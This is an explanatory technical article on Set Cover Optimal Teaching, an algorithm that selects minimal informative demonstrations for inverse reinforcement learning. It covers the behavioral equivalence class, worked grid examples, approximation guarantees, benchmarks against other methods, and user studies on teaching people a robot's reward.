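# Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT): machine teaching for inverse reinforcement learning

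## What can a learner infer about a reward from demonstrations?

Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) is an algorithm that picks a small set of demonstrations from which a learner can infer what a teacher is trying to achieve. Brown and Niekum (2019) introduced it in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It combines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, with machine teaching, which looks for the smallest set of training data that leads a learner whose algorithm is known to a target the teacher has already chosen. Working out how few demonstrations are enough requires knowing what a learner can infer from each one. Geometrically, each demonstrated choice removes part of the space of possible reward functions.

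### Environments, policies and rewards

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment using states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for being in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. Its value from a given state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward, and an optimal policy has the highest attainable value from every state.

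Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. People usually use IRL because rewards are hard to write down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of driving. To write a reward by hand, a designer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. An IRL algorithm instead estimates such weights from recordings of people driving.

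Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the expert as maximising a linear combination of known features, and Brown and Niekum do the same. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the vector w holds one weight per feature; w* is the teacher's true vector. The linear form is less restrictive than it sounds, since a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. The stronger assumption is that teacher and learner agree on the features.

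Because the reward is linear in the features, we can describe what a policy does separately from how good it is. The feature counts μ_π are the expected discounted sum of the features encountered while following π. A white cell visited now adds 1 to the count for "white", one visited on the next step adds γ, and one visited the step after that adds γ². The policy's expected return is w·μ_π. Similarly, μ(s,a) denotes the feature counts from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and w·μ(s,a) is the Q-value of that action. For a fixed policy the counts do not depend on w, so we can compute them once and then evaluate the action under any w.

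### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named degeneracy as a key issue for IRL, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Some of this ambiguity is trivial. Doubling every reward weight does not change the optimal policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Any constant reward does the same in an MDP that never ends, and the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still needs extra selection criteria to avoid returning one.

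More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity, because even the complete optimal policy is compatible with infinitely many rewards. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that under the standard models of how behaviour relates to reward, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned. They found no such guarantee for new environments.

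Brown and Niekum therefore give up on recovering w* and judge the learner by its behaviour. Let ŵ be the weights the learner infers, π̂ the optimal policy under ŵ, and π* the teacher's policy. The policy loss is

Loss(w*, ŵ) = w*·(μ_π* − μ_π̂),

which is the return lost, by the teacher's own standard, when the learner's policy replaces the teacher's. A learner whose weights are far from w* can still have a loss of exactly zero.

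### Teaching as an optimisation problem

A teacher who chooses the data can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labelled points if they are drawn at random, but about 10 if it can choose its own queries and run a binary search. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two points, one just to either side of it, and two are still enough if the required precision is a million times finer.

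A teacher often can't give a learner its knowledge directly. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who knows where the boundary between rock types lies but can convey it to a student only by showing well-chosen rocks. The right examples also depend on the learner. For example, a learner that uses ordinary least squares can infer the slope of a line through the origin from one point on it. Ridge regression shrinks its estimates towards zero, so a learner that uses it infers too shallow a slope from the same point, and the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate.

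For IRL the problem reads as follows. Given an MDP and the teacher's weights w*, find the demonstration set D that

minimises |D| subject to Loss(w*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

Here |D| counts either state–action pairs or whole trajectories, and ε is the loss the teacher will tolerate. Exact teaching (ε = 0) requires the learner to match the teacher's performance, but the learner's w can still differ from the teacher's.

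Trying every set of demonstrations to find the smallest that works is impractical even on a small grid. A ten-by-ten grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has 2^100 sets, roughly 10^30, and checking each one requires running an IRL algorithm and then solving for the policy implied by the inferred reward. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in a related problem, where the learner copies actions directly without inferring a reward. This gives some reason to doubt that a smarter algorithm could make the exact search practical.

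### The behavioral equivalence class

The way round the search is to describe the acceptable rewards directly. The behavioral equivalence class (BEC) of a policy π is the set of all weight vectors under which π is optimal. Other papers call it the consistent reward set or the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell worked out its shape, and Brown and Niekum restate their result in terms of feature counts: w belongs to BEC(π) exactly when

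w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal there, and every alternative b.

If a is optimal in s, its Q-value is at least that of b, so w·μ(s,a) ≥ w·μ(s,b), and rearranging gives the inequality. For the converse, it is enough to check one-step deviations, because a standard result for MDPs shows that a policy is optimal if deviating from it for one step and then returning to it never increases the value.

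Each inequality restricts the reward weights to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The BEC is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a cone with its tip at zero. It contains every positive multiple of each of its members, which is the scaling ambiguity in geometric form. It also always contains the zero vector, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*, and other rewards on its boundary make additional policies optimal alongside π.

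A set of demonstrations D also has a BEC, defined by the same inequalities but only for the state–action pairs in D. These are a subset of the policy's inequalities, so the BEC of D always contains the BEC of the policy and can only shrink as D grows. Computing μ(s,b) requires knowing what π does in states that D may never visit, so the teacher, who has the full policy, does this calculation.

### A six-cell grid worked by hand

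Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top row has a terminal cell, a grey cell and a white cell, from left to right. The bottom row is all white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it moves into a wall. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. There are two features, white and grey, with weights w0 and w1. The terminal cell counts as white, and the agent collects its reward once, on arrival.

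The teacher's policy heads for the terminal cell but avoids the grey one. From the top right it goes down, along the bottom row and up the left side. In that corner the agent has three distinct options:

| Action in the top right cell | What follows | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Five white cells, ending at the terminal | 4.0951 | 0 |
| Left | White, grey, terminal | 1.81 | 0.9 |
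| Up or right | One step lost against the wall, then as for down | 4.68559 | 0 |

The first entry is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951. The last is 1 + 0.9 × 4.0951, since the agent stays in place for one step and then follows the policy.

Going down must be at least as good as going left. The difference in counts is (2.2851, −0.9), and dividing by 0.9 gives

2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0.

Down must also be at least as good as bumping into the wall. That difference is (−0.59049, 0), which reduces to

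−w0 ≥ 0.

In words, white cells carry no positive reward, because otherwise the agent would loiter to collect more of it, and the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. These two inequalities define the whole BEC, because the constraints from the other cells all follow from them. For instance, from the bottom middle cell, going left must be no worse than going up through grey, which requires w0 ≥ w1. The two inequalities already guarantee this, since w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 ≤ w0 when w0 is at most zero.

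Suppose the teacher's weights are (−1, −4). A learner that infers (−1, −10) badly overestimates the penalty for grey, but it takes the same routes as the teacher, so its policy loss is zero.

The number 2.539 equals 1 + γ² + γ³, so it comes from the layout and the discount factor as much as from the teacher's preferences. Weights that work in one grid can therefore fail in another. In a three-by-three grid with the same top row, a blocked centre and white cells everywhere else, the way round passes through seven cells, and avoiding grey is optimal only if the penalty for grey is at least 3.786 times the penalty for white. A learner with weights (−1, −3) acts optimally in the six-cell grid. In the larger grid, it cuts through the grey cell from the top right corner, while the teacher goes round, and its return is about 0.19 lower under the teacher's reward.

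*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same asymmetry with a pair of white-and-grey grids. Every reward that remains possible after teaching in one layout also works in the other, but not the reverse. The paper also proves that if trajectories in a second environment can differ in feature directions that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first environment could yield, and only feedback from the second rules it out. The two grids worked through here are a milder case, because both layouts constrain both weights and the larger one only constrains them more tightly.

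A mistaken discount factor causes similar errors. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 would conclude from the teacher's detour that the penalty for grey is at least 1.375 times the penalty for white. It could then infer the weights (−1, −1.5), but with the true γ of 0.9 it would go straight through the grey cell. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that even mild errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The BEC calculation assumes both are known.

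The learner now sees one demonstration instead of the whole policy. The agent starts at the bottom right, moves left twice and then moves up into the terminal cell. Every step is optimal. The agent takes no extra steps, which gives w0 ≤ 0 as before. The only evidence about grey comes from the bottom middle cell, where the agent moved left when it could have moved up. The feature counts there are (2.71, 0) for left and (1.81, 0.9) for up, and the difference gives w0 ≥ w1. The learner can therefore infer that grey is no better than white, but not how much worse it is. The rewards consistent with the demonstration fill a 45-degree wedge in the plane, compared with about 21.5 degrees for the true BEC.

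A learner could reasonably pick (−1, −2) from that wedge. Its behaviour would match the teacher's in five of the six cells. From the top right cell, it would take the short route through grey. Under the teacher's weights of (−1, −4), that route has a return of −5.41, compared with −4.0951 for the teacher's route, so the policy loss from that starting cell is about 1.31.

If the agent had started in the top right cell, the same policy would have taken it down and then along the same bottom row. That single trajectory contains the decision behind both of the constraints that matter, so its BEC equals the BEC of the full policy. Both demonstrations are optimal, but only the second teaches the task. SCOT looks for demonstrations like the second by treating the constraints as items that a small set of trajectories must cover.

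## How does SCOT choose demonstrations, and what do its guarantees cover?

SCOT grew out of an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes (2012), which Brown and Niekum call Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM). The method, described in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, uses the same half-spaces as SCOT but measures the learner's uncertainty as the volume of weights that satisfy them all. It estimates this volume by drawing random weight vectors from a box and calculating the share that satisfies every constraint so far. It repeatedly adds the trajectory that reduces this share the most, and stops when the share falls below a threshold set by the user.

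On small problems, UVM makes sensible choices. In one of Cakmak and Lopes's maps, an agent can reach its goal through high-cost dark cells or by a longer route through low-cost light ones. UVM chose a single demonstration, starting near the point where the two routes are about equally good. On the two tasks that used this map, a learner that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well as one taught by UVM.

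### Where volume misleads

UVM's threshold limits volume, not policy loss, and the right value differs from one MDP to the next. In the six-cell grid, with each weight between −1 and 1, the BEC fills about 4.9% of the box of possible weights. UVM would never stop with a threshold of 4%, because even the complete policy leaves the whole BEC. With a threshold of 15%, the uninformative trajectory from the bottom right would be enough on its own, though it leaves 12.5% of the box, including weights that send the agent through the grey cell.

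The volume is also intractable to compute exactly in general, and estimating it by random sampling becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. For example, if the remaining cone fixes only the sign of each of 20 weights, it fills about one millionth of the box, and 100,000 random samples would all miss it about 91% of the time.

The third problem comes from ties between optimal actions. Suppose actions a and b are both optimal in state s and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner gets w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 and the reverse inequality, so the difference must be exactly zero. This confines w to a flat slice of weight space with no volume, so UVM's uncertainty estimate is zero however many different rewards lie on the slice. The greedy rule also tends to select such pairs, since nothing else reduces the volume as much. Brown and Niekum give an example in which UVM stops for this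 reason before demonstrating anything from the top right cell of a grid, leaving the learner with no evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones.

### The algorithm step by step

SCOT doesn't measure volume at all. It lists the half-spaces that define the teacher's BEC and looks for a few trajectories that between them produce the whole list. Brown and Niekum's reason for targeting the BEC is that any non-constant reward inside it gives zero policy loss, a claim that can fail on the boundary. The algorithm has six steps:

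1. Compute the optimal policy π* for the teacher's weights w*. This is the only full reinforcement learning problem that SCOT has to solve.
2. Compute the feature counts under π*. They satisfy μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′)], where s′ is the next state and μ(s′) holds the counts from following π* there. In a finite MDP this is a system of linear equations.
3. Take the difference μ(s,a) − μ(s,b) for every state, optimal action a and alternative b. Scale each difference to length one, then drop duplicates and zero vectors.
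4. Remove the redundant half-spaces with linear programming.
5. Follow π* from each possible starting state to generate candidate trajectories, and list the half-spaces that each one produces. One rollout per start is enough if π* is deterministic. If it randomises between tied actions, SCOT samples several.
6. Pick the trajectory that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left.

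In step 4, SCOT sets aside one constraint, n·w ≥ 0, and finds the lowest value n·w can take while w satisfies all the others. If that value is at least zero, the constraint is redundant and SCOT deletes it. In the six-cell grid, for example, SCOT deletes w0 − w1 ≥ 0 because the two defining constraints already imply it.

A small abstract example shows the last step. Suppose five half-spaces, h1 to h5, survive the pruning and there are four candidate trajectories:

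| Trajectory | Half-spaces it covers | New at the first pick | New at the second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1, h2, h3 | 3 | – |
| B | h3, h4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | h4, h5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | h1, h5 | 2 | 1 |

SCOT picks A and then C, which completes the cover. No single trajectory covers all five, so two is the minimum here.

Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always terminates, but their proof assumes that the candidate demonstrations together contain every optimal state–action pair. If a necessary half-space comes only from a state that no rollout visits, the loop in their pseudocode never ends. For continuous state spaces, they suggest building the list of half-spaces from the sampled rollouts. The loop then always ends, but the chosen demonstrations may not cover half-spaces that are missing from the sample.

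### Comparison with UVM

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single state–action pairs as demonstrations. For each set of demonstrations, they ran Bayesian IRL, took the maximum-likelihood reward and checked the resulting policy against the teacher's.

| Method | State–action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM, 10^5 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
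| UVM, 10^7 samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 s |
| SCOT without step 4 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 s |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | negligible |

UVM stopped adding demonstrations much too early. Using a hundred times more samples improved its results but raised the running time to nearly three hours per grid, and it still taught the wrong action in almost a fifth of states. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the early stopping, because Brown and Niekum had removed the threshold by letting UVM run until no new demonstration lowered its estimate. Ties don't fully explain it either, because in a second test, on a six-by-six grid with a deterministic teacher, UVM still chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features.

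The random baseline is the stricter comparison for SCOT. It used 20 random draws, which gave 17.7 pairs on average, presumably because repeats counted once. With about the same number of pairs, the learner's rate of wrong actions was 0.67% after SCOT and 10.1% after random teaching. Policy loss differed by only 0.014, so most of the mistakes after random teaching must have added little loss. Without redundancy removal, SCOT chose almost four times as many pairs, and the learner did not do meaningfully better.

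### How close does SCOT get to the minimum?

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor, about 0.63, applies to a different problem, in which the teacher can show only k trajectories. In that problem, greedy selection covers at least 63% as many half-spaces as the best k trajectories would. Cakmak and Lopes use the factor this way for UVM, which is correct as long as the objective counts the volume removed. SCOT, however, continues until it has covered every half-space, so its guarantee needs to bound how many trajectories that takes.

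The answer is a classical result. According to algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, a page of online lecture notes, researchers proved in the 1970s that greedy selection uses at most H(d) times the minimum number of sets. Here d is the size of the largest set, which for SCOT means the most half-spaces that any one trajectory covers, and

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d ≤ 1 + ln d.

Ho's *Worst case analysis of a class of set covering heuristics* (1982) credits Chvátal with the tight worst-case bound for the greedy algorithm. Brown and Niekum cite a 1982 paper by Wolsey for their approximation factor, but Wolsey's contribution was to extend this kind of bound to a wider class of covering problems, as described in algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization*.

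An example with 30 half-spaces in two rows of 15 shows the difference. Two trajectories are enough to cover them all, because one covers the first row and another covers the second. Four other trajectories cut across the rows. The first covers eight half-spaces in each row, the second covers four of the remaining seven in each, the third covers two of the remaining three, and the fourth covers the last one in each. Greedy starts with the trajectory that covers 16 half-spaces, because each single-row trajectory covers only 15. Each row then has seven uncovered half-spaces, so greedy picks the trajectory that adds eight, and for the same reason it then picks those that add four and two. It uses four trajectories, twice the minimum. The 63% coverage guarantee still holds throughout, since greedy has covered 24 of the 30 half-spaces, or 80%, after two picks. In the same construction with rows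 of 1,023, greedy would need ten trajectories and the minimum would still be two.

One can build an MDP where this happens. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* proves its NP-hardness result by converting any set-cover problem into a teaching problem. Each set becomes a state, each item becomes a direction on the surface of a cone, and each wrong action in a state contributes one of these directions. The learner in that paper copies actions, but the same construction works for IRL if every action leads to its own terminal state with suitable features. The example above then needs six starting states, 17 actions and three features, and SCOT picks four demonstrations when two would be enough. The construction also shows that finding the smallest set of demonstrations that reproduces a BEC is NP-hard, so any efficient algorithm will sometimes pick more demonstrations than necessary,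 unless P = NP.

*On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, by Bharti, Wright and colleagues, shows that the difficulty depends on the number of actions. The problem is easy with two actions, because each state has only one wrong action and so covers at most one item, but it is NP-hard in general with three or more. The paper gives an approximation factor of log(|A| − 1) for greedy selection, where |A| is the number of actions. Taken literally, this factor can't be right for three actions, because the natural logarithm gives 0.69 and greedy selection would have to use fewer demonstrations than the minimum. The harmonic number H(|A| − 1) is a safe replacement.

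These are worst cases, and they may be rare. The 2023 paper tested greedy selection on an artificial family of problems whose exact minimum is known, and greedy selection found the minimum at all 12 sizes. For the nine-by-nine grids, the H(d) bound is fairly tight. Each state–action pair has three alternatives, so it covers at most three half-spaces, and H(3) is about 1.83. SCOT averaged 17.16 pairs, so the smallest possible cover averaged at least about 9.4.

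Even the smallest cover may contain more demonstrations than a particular learner needs. Bharti and colleagues point out that a linear support vector machine, which picks the consistent weights with the widest margin, can learn from two examples. Covering every half-space is necessary for a learner that might pick any consistent weights. SCOT therefore assumes less about the learner than the problem Brown and Niekum set out, in which the teacher knows which IRL algorithm the learner uses.

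### Whose policy comes after the first action?

SCOT derives its half-spaces by comparing an action with its alternatives, assuming the agent follows the teacher's policy afterwards. A Bayesian IRL learner instead judges each candidate w using the policy that is optimal under w. Brown and Niekum's proof that the guarantee applies to Bayesian IRL relies on the learner's version of the comparison, but SCOT computes the teacher's version.

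The two versions agree for a complete policy, because a policy that no one-step deviation improves is optimal. They can differ for a partial demonstration, as a calculation on the six-cell grid shows. When the demonstrations are single state–action pairs, as in the comparison with UVM, the pair (top right, down) produces both half-spaces that define the BEC, 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 and −w0 ≥ 0, so SCOT stops after that pair.

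The weights w = (1, 0) reward white cells and violate the second constraint. An agent with these weights should never finish, because staying on white cells forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It can do this equally well by going down or by going up or right and bumping into the wall. Going left is worth at most 9.1. "Down" is therefore tied for the best action under w = (1, 0), so the demonstration doesn't rule these weights out. If the learner adopts them, its agent never reaches the terminal cell. Under the teacher's weights of (−1, −4), its return from the top right cell is −10, compared with −4.0951 for the teacher.

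How much damage this does depends on how the learner chooses among the remaining rewards. In the error-free limit, the likelihood of the demonstration is 1 for weights that make "down" the only optimal action, and 1/3 for weights that tie it with up and right. A maximum-likelihood learner, like the one in Brown and Niekum's comparison, would therefore pick weights from the true BEC and behave correctly. A learner that uses the whole posterior would do badly. The weights that favour loitering on white cells span 135 degrees, compared with about 21.5 for the BEC, so with a uniform prior over directions they have about 68% of the posterior probability.

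The full trajectory to the terminal cell solves the problem. Its last step moves up from the bottom left. Under w = (1, 0), that move is worth 1.9 and staying put is worth 10, so a learner that assumes error-free demonstrations must reject those weights.

The same holds for any demonstration that runs to a terminal state in a deterministic environment. If every action in it is optimal under some w, the rest of the path from each visited state achieves the highest possible value under w. Deviating once and then following the teacher's policy can't do better, so w lies in every half-space SCOT derives from that trajectory. The guarantee is weaker for single pairs, for trajectories that stop early, and for random environments, where one trajectory shows only some of the possible next states.

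Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise conclude that one-step deviations can make a demonstration look more or less informative than it is, although their concern is with teaching people rather than with SCOT's approximation guarantee. In one of their examples, a delivery robot is penalised 1 for each action and 3 for crossing mud. It goes around one patch of mud when the detour takes two extra actions, but drives through two patches when the detour would take four. A person who has seen only the first trip might expect the robot to avoid the mud on the second trip too. SCOT instead considers alternatives in which the robot deviates by one action and then returns to its usual policy, so it might avoid one patch and then cross the next. Lee and colleagues point out that no reward function in their domain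 would produce that behaviour, and they instead compare the demonstration with complete paths that are optimal under weights the person might believe.

### What the teacher has to get right

The guarantee assumes that demonstrations contain no errors. If the teacher in the six-cell grid mistakenly goes left from the top right cell, a learner that trusts the demonstration concludes that w1 ≥ 2.539·w0. This excludes the true weights (−1, −4), and further correct demonstrations can't restore them, because each new constraint can only remove weights.

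Kim and colleagues replace this assumption with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. In the grid, where the mistaken turn costs about 1.31, a limit of that size would keep the true weights. They prove that a learner can recover suitable rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrations are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. A limit that is too low can still exclude the true reward. Their method also takes the demonstrations as given, so it does not select which ones a teacher should show.

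SCOT also needs w* and a model of the environment, since it begins by computing the optimal policy and its feature counts. Brown and Niekum suggest that an agent without a model could estimate the counts from experience, but the half-spaces would then be estimates too. The need for w* is harder to avoid. For example, a good driver who can't say how much a smooth ride is worth compared with a short one has no weights to give the algorithm. In Larian and colleagues' 2026 extension, which still selects demonstrations by greedy set cover, the teacher must also know w* and the dynamics of every training environment, but not the dynamics of the environments where the learner will later act.

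## What has SCOT been used for in benchmarking and teaching?

SCOT requires the reward in advance, so it is most useful to people who already know it, such as a researcher who sets the reward in a simulation or the designers of a robot whose behaviour other people need to predict.

### Benchmarking active IRL

In active IRL, the learner chooses which demonstrations to request from an expert. It might request one from a particular cell of a grid, update its beliefs about the reward, and use those beliefs to choose the next cell. Researchers can rank query strategies by how quickly they reduce policy loss, but a ranking doesn't show how far the best strategy is from optimal. Finding the optimal sequence of queries would mean searching an enormous number of combinations, so Brown and Niekum used SCOT's demonstrations as a stand-in for that sequence.

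They tested three strategies:

- Max Entropy asks about the state where the learner is least sure what the expert would do.
- Max Infogain asks for the trajectory that should change the learner's beliefs the most.
- Max VaR (value at risk) asks about the state where the learner's current policy could plausibly lose the most, using the 95th percentile of policy loss over the rewards it still considers possible.

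The test used 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. Each query returned an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. The learner then ran Bayesian IRL and followed the optimal policy for the most probable reward. Max Entropy, Max Infogain and Max VaR performed similarly at first. After more queries, Max Entropy was no better than random, while the other two did better and Max VaR came close to SCOT. Brown and Niekum had themselves proposed Max VaR, with Yuchen Cui, in 2018.

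Later work suggests why uncertainty about actions is a poor guide to choosing demonstrations. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) used a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable however much the learner knows. A strategy based on this uncertainty chose the jail for every demonstration, and the learner learned nothing.

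The same group's *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises Max VaR. A large potential loss from one state may come from a bad choice several steps later, and asking about that later state would be more informative. This probably mattered little in Brown and Niekum's test, because a 20-step demonstration would usually include the point where the learner's path diverges from the expert's.

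Brown and Niekum treat SCOT as an approximate lower bound on the number of queries. The bound is approximate partly because greedy selection can pick more demonstrations than the minimum. SCOT is also designed to determine the whole BEC, but a learner can reach a low loss well before that, as it did with random pairs in the comparison with UVM. Because SCOT counts every uncovered half-space equally, regardless of how much missing it would increase the learner's loss, another sequence could reduce the loss faster.

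An active learner might not be able to match even the true minimum, because it has to search for the answer that a teacher already knows, as in the threshold example. A strategy that does much worse than SCOT may therefore still be the best a learner can do.

Bajgar and colleagues' first paper compares their method with random queries, single-state queries and two entropy-based strategies, but not with SCOT. Their experts sometimes make mistakes, so a learner may need to see the same decision more than once, and SCOT's count would be too low to be a realistic target. They also found that the better type of query depends on whether queries or actions are counted. A whole trajectory taught more than a single action, but less than an equal number of separately chosen actions.

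### A learner that expects to be taught

Most IRL algorithms treat demonstrations as random samples of the expert's behaviour. Brown and Niekum's Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) instead assumes that a teacher chose them to be informative. For a candidate reward R, it uses the likelihood

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ·infoGap(D, R)) × ∏ P((s,a) | R),

where the product runs over the demonstrated state–action pairs. The product is the usual Bayesian IRL likelihood, which is high when the demonstrated actions are good under R. The first factor penalises R if a teacher with that reward would have shown something more informative. The parameter λ sets how strongly the learner believes it has an informative teacher, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

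The algorithm computes infoGap as follows:

1. Find the optimal policy under R and the half-spaces that define its BEC.
2. Find the half-spaces that the actual demonstrations would produce under that policy.
3. Run SCOT for R and keep as many of its trajectories as there are in D.
4. Score the actual demonstrations and SCOT's trajectories by how closely their half-spaces match those of the policy. An exact match scores 1 and an opposite direction scores 0.
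5. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a chain of orange, white and black states in which the agent has two actions. Several policies are consistent with the single demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy for which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black were clearly the best state, an informative teacher would have started at the far left and moved all the way to the right.

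Another test of BIO-IRL used a simulated task in which a ball has to go into one of four bins at the corners of a table. The features indicate which bin the ball is in, or that it is still on the table. The appendix describes a six-by-six grid of 36 starting positions, but the main text gives 25. Across 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT supplied the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as BIO-IRL assumes.

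Human teachers fit this assumption only partly. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some people to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. When the route could help identify the goal, the showing group chose the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group. In a second experiment, people showing which coloured tiles were safe often looped between safe tiles or stayed on them when they could have moved on.

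A standard IRL algorithm still learned more from the people who were showing. But a learner that assumes optimal behaviour could infer the wrong reward from a loop, just as lingering on white cells in the six-cell grid would suggest that white is rewarding. BIO-IRL assumes that demonstrations are both optimal and informative, but human teachers sometimes give up optimality to be more informative.

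The opposite mistake is to assume that someone is teaching when they are merely acting, a problem discussed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019). Suppose a person with the weights (−1, −4) starts at the bottom right of the six-cell grid and walks to the terminal cell. The route is optimal under both (−1, −4) and (−1, −2), so ordinary Bayesian IRL finds them about equally likely. BIO-IRL assumes that a teacher with the weights (−1, −4) would have started at the top right, where one trajectory reveals the whole BEC. No single trajectory does this for (−1, −2), so BIO-IRL wrongly favors those weights.

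With redundant half-spaces removed, the information gap is about 0.065 for the true weights and either 0 or 0.049 for the wrong ones, depending on how SCOT breaks a tie. At λ = 100, the value Brown and Niekum used for ball sorting, BIO-IRL would favour the wrong weights by a factor of nearly 700 if their gap is 0, or about 5 if it is 0.049. At λ = 1, the two sets of weights would stay almost equally likely, but the learner would also gain much less from a real teacher.

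In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked novices to teach a robot arm by scoring its movements. Giving them guidance based on machine teaching improved the robot's learning by 70% on a skill that the novices hadn't practised.

### Teaching people a robot's reward

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) adapted SCOT for robots teaching people, where the robot knows the reward and the person has to infer it. They suspected that SCOT's demonstrations would be too hard for people, since each one can carry several fine distinctions and SCOT avoids repetition. They therefore showed easier demonstrations first and SCOT's last. They graded difficulty by the size of a demonstration's BEC, on the theory that a demonstration consistent with many rewards teaches less but is easier to take in. They also chose uncluttered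 scenes, and made consecutive scenes look alike except for the detail that changed the robot's behaviour, such as one extra patch of mud.

In the first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games and then predicted the best route in new layouts. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative ones. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the results showed no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. People also tended to rate the demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained.

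In a second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Ordering the demonstrations from easy to hard worked no better overall than ordering them from hard to easy. On the hardest tests, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better than those who worked up to them (46% correct against 34%). Simple, similar-looking scenes also helped on the hardest tests (45% correct against 31%), although the comparison group saw scenes the researchers had deliberately made cluttered and dissimilar.

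The size of the BEC worked better as a measure of test difficulty. Across both studies, people got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. A test is easy by this measure when many rewards lead to the same route, so a person can predict the route with only a rough idea of the robot's priorities.

Participants' comments suggest one reason SCOT did not help. Some people worked out what the robot was rewarded for, but others said they had memorised its moves and tried to match them to new layouts. People who memorise moves may benefit from repeated examples that SCOT would remove as redundant.

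In their 2022 follow-up, Lee and colleagues tested their alternative to SCOT's one-step deviations. They updated a model of the person's beliefs after each demonstration, then chose the next demonstration to shrink the remaining area of reward weights the most. This is close to UVM's approach, whose drawbacks matter less here because each game had only three features. Among the 212 people they analysed, the new method raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. It made no significant difference overall, and people reported more mental effort.

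Lee (2024) credits SCOT as the inspiration for the thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*. Lee added tests and feedback between groups of demonstrations so that the teaching could adapt to each person. Lee concluded that demonstrations pitched at a person's current understanding improve learning, but that the best teaching method probably depends on the task.

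### Teaching across several environments

The games in these studies already used more than one MDP. Each game had many layouts with the same reward, and SCOT chose demonstrations from all the layouts together. In Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), Larian and colleagues made the choice of environment a separate step and allowed other kinds of feedback alongside demonstrations.

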